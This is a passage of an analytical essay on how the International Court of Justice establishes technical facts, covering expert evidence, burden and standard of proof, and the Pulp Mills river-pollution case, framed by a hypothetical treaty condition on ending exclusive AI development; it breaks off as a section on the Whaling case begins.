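# International courts judging scientific and technical questions, and whether one could rule that exclusive AI development should end

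## How the International Court of Justice establishes technical facts

Treaties often make a legal right depend on a technical fact. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a patch of ground in the ocean is an island only if it stays above water at high tide, and two states can get different answers by measuring the same rock with different methods. People have long worried about whether international courts are fit to decide such facts in boundary and pollution disputes. The same concern would arise under a treaty that let only one international project develop the most advanced AI until certain technical conditions were met.

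The island example comes from *Le recours à des experts désignés par la Cour* (Yusuf, 2018), a speech to United Nations delegates by the then President of the International Court of Justice (ICJ). Yusuf described two ways science enters disputes between states. Sometimes the treaty uses scientific terms, so a state's rights may depend on, for example, where its continental shelf ends. In other disputes, the legal duty is clear, such as not polluting a river, but only measurement can show whether a state has broken it.

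### What the Court is and what it can do

The ICJ is the main court of the United Nations, and its fifteen judges are lawyers. Its Statute requires them to be qualified for the highest judicial office in their own countries or to have recognised competence in international law, but does not require scientific training. A state with no judge of its nationality on the bench may choose a judge for its case, but that judge must meet the same requirements, so the state cannot appoint a hydrologist who lacks these legal qualifications.

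The UN General Assembly and Security Council elect five judges to the Court every three years for nine-year terms, and a candidate needs an absolute majority in both bodies. At the latest election, on 3 November 2026, both bodies needed three rounds of voting to elect jurists from Britain, France, Jordan, Kenya and Singapore, as Xinhua's *5 jurists elected judges of Int'l Court of Justice* (2026) reported. By convention, seats are distributed among regional groups and the Council's five permanent members, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *The 2026 ICJ Election* (2026). The closest thing to selection for expertise happens inside the Court, when the judges form a smaller chamber for a category of cases. The *Rules of Court* (1978) require them to consider any special knowledge that their colleagues have of the subject.

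The Court cannot take up a matter on its own initiative. It can hear a contentious case, a dispute between states that ends in a judgment binding on them, only if those states consent. According to *The Court at a glance*, a leaflet for the public from the International Court of Justice (ICJ), a state can consent by special agreement for one dispute, or by a general declaration that accepts the Court's jurisdiction towards any other state that has made one. It can also consent through a jurisdiction clause, a treaty article in which states agree in advance that disputes about the treaty may go to a named court. More than 300 treaties have a clause naming the ICJ. Companies, scientific institutes and private persons cannot be parties to these cases.

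Some contentious cases do not allege that a state broke the law. Yusuf distinguished "violation claims" from "legal situation claims", in which a state asks the Court to declare what rights the parties have, as in most boundary disputes. A request to declare that a treaty condition has been met would presumably be a legal situation claim, so it could succeed even if no state had done anything wrong.

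The Court also gives advisory opinions, which are non-binding answers to legal questions from authorised UN bodies. Under Chapter XIV of the UN Charter, the General Assembly and the Security Council may ask any legal question. Other UN organs and agencies may ask legal questions within the scope of their activities if the Assembly authorises them. A single state cannot ask for an opinion. A purely factual question, such as whether a river is clean, would not qualify by itself, although a legal question may involve a lot of science.

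A judgment in a contentious case is final and cannot be appealed. A party can apply for revision only if it discovers a decisive fact that neither it nor the Court knew at the time of the judgment, and it must apply within six months of the discovery and ten years of the judgment. That wording suits a lost map found in an archive better than a measurement that was correct at the time but is now out of date, or a scientific consensus that has changed. The judgment binds only the parties. If the case concerns the meaning of a treaty with other members, those members have a right to intervene, and the Court's reading of the treaty also binds those that do.

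The Court's judgments are binding, but the means of enforcing them are weak. Every UN member undertakes to comply with judgments against it. If a state does not, the other side may turn to the Security Council, which may act "if it deems necessary". Any of the five permanent members can veto such action, although they have no veto when the Council elects judges. The United States vetoed a draft resolution that called for full and immediate compliance with the judgment Nicaragua had won against it in 1986 (Security Council Report, *S/18428*). Even so, the United Nations (2012) calls outright failure to comply "exceptional in practice".

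### How technical knowledge reaches the judges

The judges are lawyers, so they mostly have to get technical knowledge from others. The Court's Statute and Rules provide several ways to do this, and judges have also used one that neither text describes. These methods differ mainly in what a state can do about evidence it thinks is wrong.

| Route | Governing articles | How it works | What each side may do in reply |
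|---|---|---|---|
| Expert counsel | Statute 42–43 | A specialist speaks as a member of a state's legal team, without making an expert's declaration | Answer in its own speeches; it cannot cross-examine. Judges may ask counsel for explanations (Rules 61) |
| Party-appointed expert | Rules 57, 62–65 | A state names its expert before the hearing; the Court can also arrange for an expert to attend. The expert declares that the statement will match his or her sincere belief | Cross-examine the expert; judges may also put questions |
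| Court-appointed expert | Statute 50; Rules 67–68 | The Court issues an order that fixes the subject, the number of experts and the procedure, and where appropriate pays them | Speak before the Court makes the order; comment on the report |
| Assessor | Statute 30; Rules 9, 21 | The judges choose a specialist by secret ballot, who sits with them and joins their deliberations but has no vote | Request an assessor before the written stage closes; the Rules give no right to comment on private advice |
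| International organisation | Statute 34; Rules 69 | The Court asks an organisation of states for information, or the organisation volunteers it | Ask the Court to request it; comment on volunteered information if the Court authorises this |
| Site visit | Statute 44; Rules 66 | The Court gathers evidence at the place in dispute | Request a visit; give views on its conditions |
| Undisclosed expert | No article on experts; the Court relies on its power to appoint staff (Statute 21) | A specialist helps the judges in private as a temporary official | Nothing, and it may not know that the specialist exists |

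States long preferred to present their scientists as expert counsel, who are not cross-examined. Yusuf complained that this left their statements untested, and the Court criticised the practice in a 2010 judgment. Since then, the Court has begun writing to the parties before hearings to ask them to call as witnesses the experts their pleadings rely on. Yusuf thought in 2018 that expert counsel had more or less disappeared, and Devaney agrees in *Reappraising the Role of Experts in Recent Cases* (2021).

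However, cross-examination does not make a party-appointed expert neutral, since no sensible government calls a scientist who would damage its case. According to Yusuf, questioning can show where two experts disagree and which differences in method explain the disagreement. The judges may then understand the disagreement but still not know who is right.

Article 50 of the Statute lets the Court entrust an enquiry or an expert opinion to any individual, body, bureau, commission or other organisation, at any time, so the judges could appoint a standing scientific institute as well as a professor. The Court seldom uses this power. Yusuf counted four occasions, in three disputes, up to October 2018. Al-Khasawneh and Simma point out in their *Joint Dissenting Opinion* (2010) that the parties may comment on the report but have no right to cross-examine the expert who wrote it. A court-appointed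 expert is more independent than a party's expert but, at least under the rules, is tested less thoroughly.

Assessors would be the only people other than the judges to take part in the Court's deliberations, which are secret. An assessor could correct a judge's misreading of a graph as soon as the judge made it, and the parties would never hear of it. Public international organisations can also give the Court information, but the Rules define them as organisations of states. A university, company or charity therefore cannot use that route, although the Court could still appoint one under Article 50.

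Undisclosed experts, often called "experts fantômes", have caused the most trouble. Their conclusions never become public. The best evidence that the Court has used them comes from its former President Sir Robert Jennings, whom Al-Khasawneh and Simma quote. He wrote in 1996 that the Court had "not infrequently employed cartographers, hydrographers, geographers, linguists" and even specialised legal experts, and had on the whole felt no need to inform the public or the parties. Philippe Couvreur, the Court's Registrar (the head of its permanent staff), later described such experts as temporary staff members who give internal scientific opinions under an oath of confidentiality.

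Yusuf rejected the criticism. He said these people were temporary Registry officials who helped the Court put its decisions into concrete form and gave individual judges information on request, not "ghosts" or "experts" within the meaning of the Statute. They submitted no reports, he argued, so there was nothing to show the parties.

This does not fully answer the objection. Couvreur describes these officials as giving scientific opinions, which can influence a judge even if they are never written down, and neither state has a chance to correct a mistaken one. Al-Khasawneh and Simma were willing to excuse the practice where the science was marginal to a case, but thought it unacceptable where the parties were disputing the science itself. Drawing an agreed boundary line on a chart seems to be a marginal use.

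### What the judges do with the evidence

The Court admits almost any evidence and then decides how much weight to give it, as Tomka (2014), then President of the Court, explained in *Speech by H.E. Judge Peter Tomka*. It gives little weight to hearsay and treats with caution any material that a party has prepared specially for the case or that comes from a single source. It prefers records made at the time by people with direct knowledge, and it pays particular attention to reliable evidence in which a state's own representative admits something unfavourable to that state. When weighing an official report, the judges consider who produced it, how, and whether anyone disputes it.

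The Court is stricter about timing. Once the written stage has closed, a state can produce a new document only if the other side consents or the Court authorises it, although speakers at the hearing may still refer to a readily available publication. In a dispute about a river, this rule mostly keeps the proceedings orderly, but in a field where the findings change every few months, the judges could end up relying on evidence that specialists already consider out of date.

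The outcome depends on three legal rules as well as the weight of the evidence. The burden of proof determines which side loses if nobody establishes the fact. The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be before a court treats a fact as established. The standard of review is how closely a court re-examines a judgment that another body or state has made.

Suppose that a treaty closes a shared lake to fishing until it holds 10,000 adult trout. Northland wants to fish and asks the Court to declare that the condition holds; Southland objects. Each brings a survey, and by the end of the hearing the judges think it 60 per cent likely that the lake holds 10,000 trout. (Real judges do not put a figure on it, but the figure makes the logic easier to see.)

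If Northland bears the burden of proof and the standard is the balance of probabilities, it wins, because its case is 60 per cent likely to be right and anything above 50 per cent is enough. If the standard is 95 per cent, Northland loses on the same surveys. If the treaty instead let fishing resume unless Southland proved that the trout were still too few, Southland would lose under either standard, because its case is only 40 per cent likely to be right. Who bears the burden therefore matters more when a court demands more proof. Northland wins at the lower standard whoever bears the burden, while at the higher one whichever state bears it loses.

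The standard of review matters if the treaty assigned the trout count to a lake commission, which has already reported 9,000. A court that decided the matter afresh would find for Northland, because it thinks Northland is 60 per cent likely to be right. A court that asked only whether the commission had used a reasonable method might well accept the commission's figure, in which case Northland would lose even though the judges thought it was probably right.

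The Court normally requires a state to prove the facts it alleges, but Tomka stressed that this rule is not absolute. In the *Diallo* case, Guinea complained of how the Democratic Republic of the Congo had treated one of its nationals. The Court adjusted the burden of proof because the Congolese authorities were better placed to show what they had done. A state may also be the only one with access to the evidence. The Court can ask for a document and formally note a refusal, and in its 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment it allowed itself to draw flexible inferences of fact against a state that had declined to produce one.

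The standard of proof is less settled. Tomka gave the usual standard as a preponderance of the evidence, which is Northland's 50 per cent. Bills, in a thesis, finds that the Court adapts the standard to the context, speaking of "conclusive" or "fully conclusive" evidence where the allegations are grave and asking for "sufficient" evidence elsewhere. If a treaty does not set the standard, its signatories leave that choice to the judges. The standard of review has drawn attention more recently, and Mbengue (2016), in *Scientific Fact-finding at the International Court of Justice*, looks to the World Trade Organization's case law for guidance on it.

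Court-appointed experts complicate the burden of proof. If a state fails to prove its case and the Court's own expert then proves it, the Court has in effect helped that state. Yusuf took this risk seriously and wanted the Court to consider how the parties behave when deciding whether to appoint an expert. An appointment is useful when the parties materially disagree about the science and the case depends on it, but the Court may not need an expert when they have no such disagreement. An expert can also help when one state refuses to appear, since the Court must still satisfy itself that the other's claim is well founded in fact. Yusuf allowed for an exception when a case concerns something like the global environment. The Court might then need an independent opinion even if the two governments agree, because the rules protect people who are not before the Court.

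### Whether judges can weigh science at all

Everyone in this debate agrees that judges, not scientists, should decide cases. Al-Khasawneh and Simma, who are as critical of the Court as anyone, leave the interpretation of legal terms, the legal classification of facts and the burden of proof to the judges. Yusuf does the same, and adds that scientific terms in a treaty are also for the judges to interpret. The dispute is over how to establish what the data show.

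Al-Khasawneh and Simma argue that judges cannot take that step alone. For example, a court without expert help cannot tell whether a two-dimensional or a three-dimensional model is the right way to study a river's flow. It can still decide the point by holding that the state which relied on the model has not proved its claim. The judgment will look like an ordinary application of the burden of proof, and readers will not be able to tell whether the evidence was weak or the judges did not understand it. This seems to be the most serious criticism of the Court's methods, since it applies even when every judge is careful and impartial.

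Tomka answered by citing the Court's 2014 judgment on Japanese whaling, which he told the UN delegates was "further and incontrovertible proof" that it could handle large amounts of highly technical evidence. Because Tomka had presided over that case, his remark carries little weight under the Court's own test, which favours admissions against interest. According to Yusuf, the Court also treated the central issue as one of treaty interpretation and so saw no need to appoint experts, though some judges objected. Because the Court avoided the scientific question, the case does not show that it could have answered it. The case does support a more modest claim, which Devaney accepts, that hearings improve when each side can question the other's experts.

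*Are International Judges Afraid of Science* (2011) sums up a position between these two. Judges can and should evaluate all kinds of evidence, including scientific evidence, but they should appoint experts when they need them rather than rely only on what the parties bring. The standard worry is that the expert becomes the real judge. Yusuf had replied to this in a 2010 declaration that Mbengue quotes. An expert explains the facts and says whether the methods behind them are scientifically valid, while the Court decides how much weight to give the explanation. The Court also need not hand over everything, and should begin by identifying the points on which it needs help. This is hard, because judges have to understand a subject fairly well to know which parts of it they do not understand.

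Devaney attributes much of the difficulty to the Court's Statute and Rules, which are so brief about experts that each state arrives with its own idea of what an expert is for. The Court's habit of deferring to the parties has let these differences grow. Devaney proposes two Practice Directions, which are instructions the Court issues to the states appearing before it. One would set out how the parties examine each other's experts and how independent those experts must be. The other would set out how the Court appoints its own experts. In a thesis on the same problem, Lima proposes judging each way of using experts by its transparency, its fairness to the parties and its effect on the judges' independence. Undisclosed experts do badly on at least the first two.

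Devaney's scheme is attractive because it requires very little of governments. Amending the Statute takes the same procedure as amending the UN Charter, whereas the Court adopts Practice Directions by itself, as it did in 2013 for photographs and video. But a Practice Direction cannot change the Statute, and under Article 50 the Court "may" appoint an expert, so judges who feel able to manage without one would still be free to do so.

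## Pulp Mills: deciding a pollution dispute without independent experts

In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the ICJ decided the case without appointing its own expert. Argentina had accused Uruguay of letting a paper-pulp mill pollute the river between them. Both governments filed large amounts of scientific data and disagreed about what the data meant. The Court criticised the use of expert counsel in this case, and Al-Khasawneh and Simma wrote their dissent.

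### The treaty and the mills

The River Uruguay marks part of the border between the two countries. In 1975 they signed a treaty on its use, the Statute of the River Uruguay, and set up a joint river commission known by its Spanish acronym, CARU. The commission writes water-quality rules and monitors the river. Each country has one vote and the treaty has no way to break a tie, so, as *Separate Opinion of Judge Greenwood* points out, CARU can decide only what both governments accept.

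Under the 1975 treaty, a country planning works that could affect the river must first tell CARU, which has 30 days to make a preliminary decision on whether the works might cause significant damage to the other country. Unless CARU clears the project, the country must then send its plans to its neighbour, which has 180 days to object. If the neighbour objects, the two countries have another 180 days to negotiate. If they still disagree, either may go to the Court under the treaty's jurisdiction clause.

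Uruguay did not follow these steps. In October 2003 it gave the Spanish company ENCE an initial authorisation for a mill near the town of Fray Bentos, and sent Argentina the environmental assessment eighteen days later. In February 2005 it authorised a second mill nearby, Orion, for the Finnish company Botnia. Argentina received the file on Orion only between August 2005 and January 2006, when the two governments were already negotiating. During those negotiations, Uruguay let Botnia start building the chimney and the concrete foundations.

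ENCE gave up its site in September 2006. The official reason was physical problems with the location, but *ICC-Commissioned Independent Experts and Environmental Disputes* (2011) mentions a belief that the company wanted to avoid the growing protests. Botnia went ahead, and the Orion mill began operating on 9 November 2007.

Argentina applied to the Court on 4 May 2006 and asked it to halt the work until judgment. The judges refused in July, so the mill had been running for almost two years by the hearings of September 2009. The judges could therefore look at what it had done to the river, whereas before construction they would have had only forecasts.

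On 20 April 2010, the Court held by thirteen votes to one that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties to inform CARU, notify Argentina and negotiate before authorising work. It held by eleven to three that Uruguay had not breached its substantive duties, which include preventing pollution. It also held that general international law now requires a state to assess the environmental impact of an industrial project that may do significant harm across a border, but left the content of the assessment to each state.

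Argentina wanted the mill pulled down. The judges unanimously refused, because Uruguay had broken no substantive duty and had been free to build once the negotiations failed. Argentina's only remedy was a declaration that Uruguay had broken its procedural duties. Al-Khasawneh and Simma thought this undervalued those duties, since the two countries might have agreed on a better site if they had followed the procedure.

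### How the evidence reached the judges

The judges had plenty of data. Keith (2010), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Keith*, counted thirty sites for testing the river's water. Argentina ran ten, Uruguay's environment agency (DINAMA) sixteen and Botnia four. Argentina's main scientific report, over 400 pages long, came from teams at two national universities. Uruguay relied on DINAMA and on EcoMetrix, a consultancy working for the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that lends to private companies. The IFC had helped finance the mill.

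Much of this material arrived late. Argentina filed its last main pleading less than three months after the mill opened, so it could do little more than suggest what might happen. In June 2009 the two governments agreed to file new documents, and the Court allowed it. According to Keith, those documents and some that Uruguay added in September were central to the Court's conclusions. When Argentina tried to add more documents during the hearings, Uruguay objected and the Court excluded them.

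A judge asked both sides how the Court should weigh the conflicting reports. Uruguay wanted the Court to give "special weight" to the IFC's consultants and to be cautious about experts whom a party had hired for the case. Argentina said that an independent author must have no personal interest in the outcome and must not work for a government, and that the Court should also consider how careful and complete each report was. Uruguay's test favoured its own side, and the IFC may not have been neutral about a mill to which it had lent money. The CAO found that the IFC had dealt thoroughly with emissions to air and water when it assessed the project, but the CAO is the IFC's own complaints office.

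The judges saw no need for a general discussion of which experts' reports were more reliable. They said they would determine the facts themselves, and would "principally weigh and evaluate the data" rather than the conflicting interpretations that the parties and their experts had offered.

This approach has some merit, because neither government challenged the other's measurements. But a measurement can't prove anything until someone interprets it. Judges who set aside both sides' interpretations have to supply their own, which no one can test by cross-examining them.

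The Court was more critical of how the scientists had appeared. Juan Carlos Colombo, whose name the judgment attaches to part of Argentina's scientific report, and the hydrologist Howard Wheater addressed the judges as members of Argentina's legal team. The engineer Neil McCubbin did the same for Uruguay. The Court said such people would have been more useful to it as expert witnesses, who could be questioned. Greenwood went further and called the practice unhelpful to the judges and unfair to the other side. The unfairness was smaller here only because both governments had done it.

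Al-Khasawneh and Simma agreed with the criticism but thought the Court shared the blame. This seems right, because the judges could have asked both governments before the hearings to present their scientists for questioning, as the Court now does, instead of complaining afterwards.

Argentina also tried to shift the burden of proof. It argued that the 1975 treaty takes a precautionary approach, under which a state should not wait for full scientific certainty before preventing serious harm. Argentina said Uruguay should therefore have to prove the mill harmless, or the two sides should at least bear an equal burden. The Court held that precaution might help in interpreting the treaty but did not reverse the usual burden of proof, and that nothing in the treaty divided it equally. It added that Uruguay, as the respondent, should still help by providing any evidence it had.

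Argentina complained that Uruguay had far better access to data about the waste water leaving the mill. The judges replied that Argentina had produced plenty of its own data and had been able to see Uruguay's.

The majority never said how convincing Argentina's proof had to be. Greenwood thought the balance of probabilities was enough, because a higher standard would make environmental cases almost impossible to win. Yet the judgment refers variously to a lack of "clear", "convincing" and "conclusive" evidence, and conclusive evidence means much more than a 51 per cent probability. Greenwood agreed with the result because Argentina had failed to meet even the lower standard. The other judges in the majority may have had a higher one in mind.

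### Turning scientific questions into limits

Under the 1975 treaty, pollution means putting substances or energy with "harmful effects" into the water. Biologists could argue for a long time about which effects are harmful. The ICJ mostly avoided that argument by comparing measurements with numerical limits.

The court looked first to CARU's Digest, the commission's collection of rules, because it recorded what both countries had agreed. But the Digest set no specific limits for the disputed substances in the mill's effluent and left the matter to each country. The judges then used Uruguay's own regulations and the permit Uruguay had given Botnia.

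| Issue | Evidence | Limit and who set it | Why the Court found no breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissolved oxygen in the river | Argentina alleged an average of 3.8 mg/L; DINAMA reported 9.4 | At least 5.6 mg/L (CARU) | Argentina's figure appeared to measure something else |
| Chlorinated organics (AOX) in effluent | 13 mg/L on one day | At most 6 mg/L (Uruguay's permit) | No convincing evidence of a lasting problem |
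| Phosphorus in effluent | Average of 0.59 mg/L in 2008 | At most 5 mg/L (Uruguayan decree) | Well within the limit |
| Phosphorus in the river | Above the limit | At most 0.025 mg/L for uses such as drinking water (Uruguayan decree) | Levels were already high, the mill added little and Uruguay was compensating |
| Phenolic substances in the river | 0.0005 to 0.012 mg/L | At most 0.001 mg/L (CARU) | The river had exceeded the limit long before the mill opened |
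| Nonylphenols in the river | Highest near the mill and in the algal bloom | Argentina cited European Union standards | No clear link to the mill |
| Dioxins and furans | High levels in one fish | Argentina alleged no breach of a limit | No clear link to the mill |
| Algal bloom of February 2009 | Satellite images; effluent products in the algae | None | Argentina had not proved the cause |

Limits that both countries agreed in CARU are a fair way to judge either of them, but a limit that Uruguay set for a mill it wanted to approve deserves less trust. The treaty offers some protection, since it forbids both countries to weaken the technical requirements already in their law, and the Uruguayan decree dates from 1979, long before anyone proposed the mills. But the limit for chlorinated organics came from the 2005 permit itself.

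Argentina's oxygen claim was the easiest to answer. At the hearings, Argentina argued for the first time that the river's dissolved oxygen averaged 3.8 mg/L (milligrams per litre), citing figures from Uruguay's state water company. That would have broken CARU's limit, which is a minimum because fish need dissolved oxygen. Uruguay replied that the figures were for *oxidabilidad*, the water's demand for oxygen, so a lower number was better. The judges checked the claim against other measurements. EcoMetrix's samples were all above the minimum, DINAMA's average was far above it, and Argentina's own scientists had called the river's oxygen levels normal. A careful reader could have done this without a chemist, and the judges did it well.

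Chlorinated organics, which come from bleaching the pulp, are a harder case. On 9 January 2008, two months after the mill opened, its effluent contained 13 mg/L, more than twice the limit. The permit, however, let Botnia average its results over a year. If the effluent had contained 5 mg/L on each of the other 364 days, the yearly average would have been 5.02 mg/L and the mill would have complied. The Court held that Argentina had not shown that the January reading was more than an isolated episode. That is reasonable if the damage depends on the yearly total, but less so if one bad day can do lasting harm, and the judges did not discuss which was true.

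### The river's flow and the phosphorus problem

The two governments also disagreed about how water moves past Fray Bentos. This matters because a mill's waste collects where the river is too slow to dilute it and carry it away. Argentina used a three-dimensional computer model, based on about a year of sonar readings of the current at ten depths. Botnia's assessment used a two-dimensional model, and EcoMetrix used both kinds. Both governments accepted that the river often flows backwards at this point and sometimes barely moves, but they disagreed about how this affected the waste.

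The Court saw no need to examine the models. It reasoned that CARU "must have taken into account" how much waste the river could absorb when it set its water-quality standards. The judges could not find a breach unless Argentina showed that the mill's discharges had exceeded those standards. The Court added that the two countries should revise the standards if they proved inadequate, particularly at Fray Bentos.

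The Court's reasoning depends heavily on the assumption in "must have". The countries adopted the water-quality part of the Digest in 1990, twelve years before ENCE proposed the first mill, and the judges cited no evidence that CARU had studied how effluent would behave at Fray Bentos. However, neither government had argued that the standards ignored the river's flow, and the Court could hardly rewrite rules that both countries had accepted.

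CARU had no standard for phosphorus, a nutrient that feeds algae. Argentina had none either, so the Court used Uruguay's two limits, one for effluent and one for the river. The mill's effluent was well within the limit, but the river already had too much phosphorus. A strict reading of the river limit would have ruled out any new discharge, but the judges looked instead at the mill's share of the total. By Uruguay's figures, which Argentina did not dispute, about 19,000 tonnes of phosphorus enter the river each year, and the mill added about 15 tonnes in 2008, or 0.08 per cent.

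DINAMA had been more worried in February 2005, when it expected the mill to emit 20 tonnes of phosphorus and 200 tonnes of nitrogen a year, about as much as the untreated sewage of a city of 65,000 people. Toxic algal blooms were already becoming more frequent in the river, and DINAMA advised accepting the discharge only if Botnia offset any increase. In 2008 Botnia and the state water company agreed on a scheme to treat the sewage of Fray Bentos. The Court counted Uruguay's compensation measures in its favour and found no breach.

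Algae near the mill respond to the concentration of phosphorus in the water around them, not to the mill's share of the whole river's yearly phosphorus. That concentration depends on the flow, which the judges had decided not to examine. Some arithmetic suggests that Uruguay was probably right anyway. It told the Court that the river would dilute the effluent a thousandfold by the time any of it reached a wetland a few kilometres upstream. At that dilution, the average effluent of 2008 would add about 0.0006 mg/L of phosphorus, roughly a fortieth of the river limit. The effluent would exceed the limit on its own only if the river diluted it less than about 24 times. A hydrologist could have told the judges whether dilution near the mill ever fell that low.

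### When no limit could answer the question

On 4 February 2009 a bloom of blue-green algae appeared on the river. Argentina blamed nutrients from the mill. Uruguay suggested that the bloom had started far upstream, or that sewage from the crowds at the yearly carnival in Gualeguaychú, on the Argentine side, had fed it. The two sides seemed to agree that algae grow when high temperatures, plentiful nutrients and slow or reversed currents come together. The Court set out these positions, then held that Argentina had not established the cause to the Court's satisfaction. It did not explain whether the judges found Uruguay's account more likely or could not choose between the two accounts.

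CARU did have a limit for phenolic substances, which can be toxic to fish, and levels in the river exceeded it, in one measurement by a factor of twelve. Argentina said that the river had met the limit before the mill opened. Uruguay's records showed that it had not, and EcoMetrix had found the highest values on the Argentine side in 2006. Although the limit had been exceeded, the Court found too little evidence that the mill was responsible.

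The weakest reasoning concerns nonylphenols, chemicals that form when certain detergents break down. Argentina's scientists took 46 water samples and found the highest concentrations in front of and just downstream from the mill, and in the algal bloom. They also reported that levels in the riverbed there had risen quickly between September 2006 and February 2009, although the mill did not start running until fourteen months into that period. They suspected that the source was detergents used to wash the pulp and clean the plant.

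Uruguay answered with sworn statements from Botnia officials that the mill had never used such detergents. The judgment cites one, dated 2 October 2009, the last day of the hearings. The ICJ mentioned Uruguay's categorical denial and the lack of clear evidence linking the chemicals to the mill. Yet the Court normally treats material prepared by a party for the case with caution, and these statements came from the company whose mill was in dispute. A court-appointed chemist could have tested the effluent and the cleaning products.

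### Whether the Court could authorise the mill

Argentina also argued that the 1975 treaty made the Court the final decision-maker on disputed projects. On this reading, once negotiations had failed, Uruguay could not build until the judges had ruled. Uruguay replied that this would let either country block the other's development by objecting to it. The delay could be long, since this case took almost four years.

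The Court rejected Argentina's reading in paragraph 154 of the judgment. The treaty allowed the Court to settle disputes about its meaning and whether a country had complied with it, but did not give the Court the role of "deciding in the last resort" whether to authorise a project. After the negotiating period, a country could build at its own risk. Greenwood explained that the other country might sue, and the Court might order the builder to restore the river's former state or pay damages.

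Vinuesa (2010), whom Argentina had chosen as judge ad hoc, argued in *Dissenting opinion Judge ad hoc Vinuesa* that a disagreement about a planned project is itself a dispute about applying the treaty. The Court therefore has to resolve it, even if that means judging whether the project is viable. Al-Khasawneh and Simma left open whether construction had to stop in the meantime, but they also thought that Article 12 of the treaty gave the Court a special role before a project went ahead. When the countries could not agree, it was to assess the risks and become "the primary adjudicator on technical and/or scientific matters".

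The majority has the better reading of the text. Article 12 only refers the parties to the treaty's ordinary jurisdiction clause, and neither provision mentions permission to build. But the difference between ruling on a project and authorising it is smaller than paragraph 154 suggests. Greenwood, who voted with the majority, accepted that a country could go to the Court as soon as negotiations failed, and that the judges would then have to decide whether the proposed works would break the treaty. If they found that the works would, a government that respects the Court would treat the ruling much like the refusal of a permit.

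In practice, paragraph 154 means nobody has to wait for the Court's approval before acting. Governments that want to require a court's approval will have to write that into their treaty.

### Whether the judges needed experts

Al-Khasawneh and Simma argued only that judges without expert help could not know whether the mill had polluted the river. They also admitted that experts would influence the law as well as the facts, a point that defenders of court-appointed experts tend to play down. Judges may need scientists to help them decide what a legal term such as "significant" damage means in a particular case.

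Keith gave the fullest defence of the majority, and Greenwood endorsed it. Neither government had asked for a court-appointed expert. A new enquiry could have added little to the many thousands of measurements, some taken before the case began. An expert opinion would only have covered questions the parties' experts had already argued about. Judges also need to resolve only the scientific disputes that affect the outcome, and Keith did not think the river's flow was one of them.

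Keith's best evidence came from Argentina's own report, which found that sodium levels posed no risk and that chlorinated organics in the river were below the German standard (the river had no standard of its own). The report described its main result as detecting changes that could serve as an "early warning" of greater damage later. Keith treated such statements partly as admissions against Argentina's interest, and they suggest that serious damage had not yet happened. Al-Khasawneh and Simma could answer that a treaty meant to prevent pollution is supposed to require action on early warnings.

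*Declaration of Judge Yusuf* takes a position between the two. Yusuf voted with the majority but thought the Court should have appointed experts. The two governments had measured the river's flow at different stations, depths and dates, and used different sampling techniques for water quality, so their results were hard to compare. Keith, by contrast, was impressed by how consistent the measurements were.

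Both judges can be right, because they were thinking of different uses for the data. If every set of samples shows oxygen well above the minimum, a difference in sampling depth between teams hardly matters. But to show that a mill has raised the level of a pollutant, a scientist has to compare the water before and after the mill opened, and upstream and downstream of it, and differences in method can create a trend in those comparisons or hide one.

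The majority therefore has the better argument on whether measurements met the limits. The margins for oxygen and for phosphorus in the effluent were so wide that an expert would have changed nothing. The dissenters are more persuasive about causes, especially those of the algal bloom and the nonylphenols. Keith's point that an expert would have repeated the parties' work is weak here, since the Court's expert would not have worked for either party. Nor does it matter much that neither side asked for an expert, because Article 50 of the Court's Statute does not require a request.

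Experts would probably not have changed the outcome. Argentina had to prove its case, and neither Yusuf nor the two dissenters pointed to a finding they thought was wrong. Even a proven link between the mill and the nonylphenols would not have shown that the amounts were harmful. But with experts' help, the Court could have given Argentina reasons on several points where it said only briefly that Argentina had not proved its claim. Yusuf worried that mistakes about facts would damage the Court's credibility and discourage states from bringing it scientific disputes. To avoid this, the judges should consider early in each case whether they need an expert.

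### Joint monitoring after the judgment

The Court ended by reminding both countries that Uruguay had to keep monitoring the mill and that both had to keep letting CARU do the same. Four months later, Argentina and Uruguay's *Agreement by exchange of notes* (2010) set up a scientific committee inside CARU, with two scientists from each country. MercoPress (2010) reported that the agreement ended the long dispute.

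Under the agreement, DINAMA takes duplicate samples at the mill and gives one set to the committee, whose members may visit up to twelve times a year. Argentina accepted the same arrangement for the mouth of the River Gualeguaychú on its side. The committee sends its conclusions to CARU, where either government can still block a decision. The agreement also required CARU to publish the results.

Argentina and Uruguay were slow to publish the monitoring results. In 2012 Uruguay's foreign minister, Luis Almagro, had to answer a legislator who had asked for the reports months earlier and received no reply. Almagro said that foreign laboratories had confirmed that the mill did not contaminate the river, according to MercoPress (2012). The two countries first published results together in October 2016. CARU (2016) described 50 rounds of sampling at the mill and at the mouth of the Gualeguaychú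 between June 2011 and July 2015, and another 32 in the River Uruguay.

Some of the scientists had already worked on the case. CARU lists Eugenio Lorenzo and Esteban Lyons as committee members from the start, and Colombo as a member for the first year. Lorenzo had been in Uruguay's delegation at the Court, and Lyons and Colombo in Argentina's. Scientists from opposing delegations were now collecting the same samples, which gave both governments a shared set of data.

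They interpreted the results differently. MercoPress's *Uruguayan pulp mill passes pollution tests* (2016) reported that the mill had passed and that the Argentine side was more polluted. In Argentina, El Cronista reported that the study confirmed contamination, and listed substances that had exceeded their limits at the mouth of the Gualeguaychú, including cadmium, nickel and the weedkiller atrazine. It complained that the official summary did not show by how much.

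If the mill did pass, that result is consistent with the Court's finding on compliance. However, samples from 2011 onwards cannot show what caused the bloom of February 2009. The monitoring has continued. CARU's *Monitoreo en el río Uruguay en la zona de influencia* (2023) covers the water, sediment and living things that the committee sampled near the mill in 2019.

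## Whaling in the Antarctic: testing a research programme against its own aims

Four years after *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice decided *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)* (2014), a scientific dispute in which lawyers and judges had questioned both sides' experts. It ruled that Japan's whaling in the Southern Ocean was not "for purposes of scientific research" and so broke an international ban. The judges asked whether the hunt was a reasonable way to reach the aims Japan had set for it. They appointed no expert of their own and declined to define science.

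### The exemption for research

The 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling sets catch limits in a Schedule. The International Whaling Commission, on which every member state has a seat, can amend the Schedule by a three-quarters majority, but an amendment does not bind a state that objects. In 1982 the commission set all commercial catch limits at zero. Japan objected, then withdrew its objection in 1986. Australia attributed the withdrawal to the threat of American trade sanctions.

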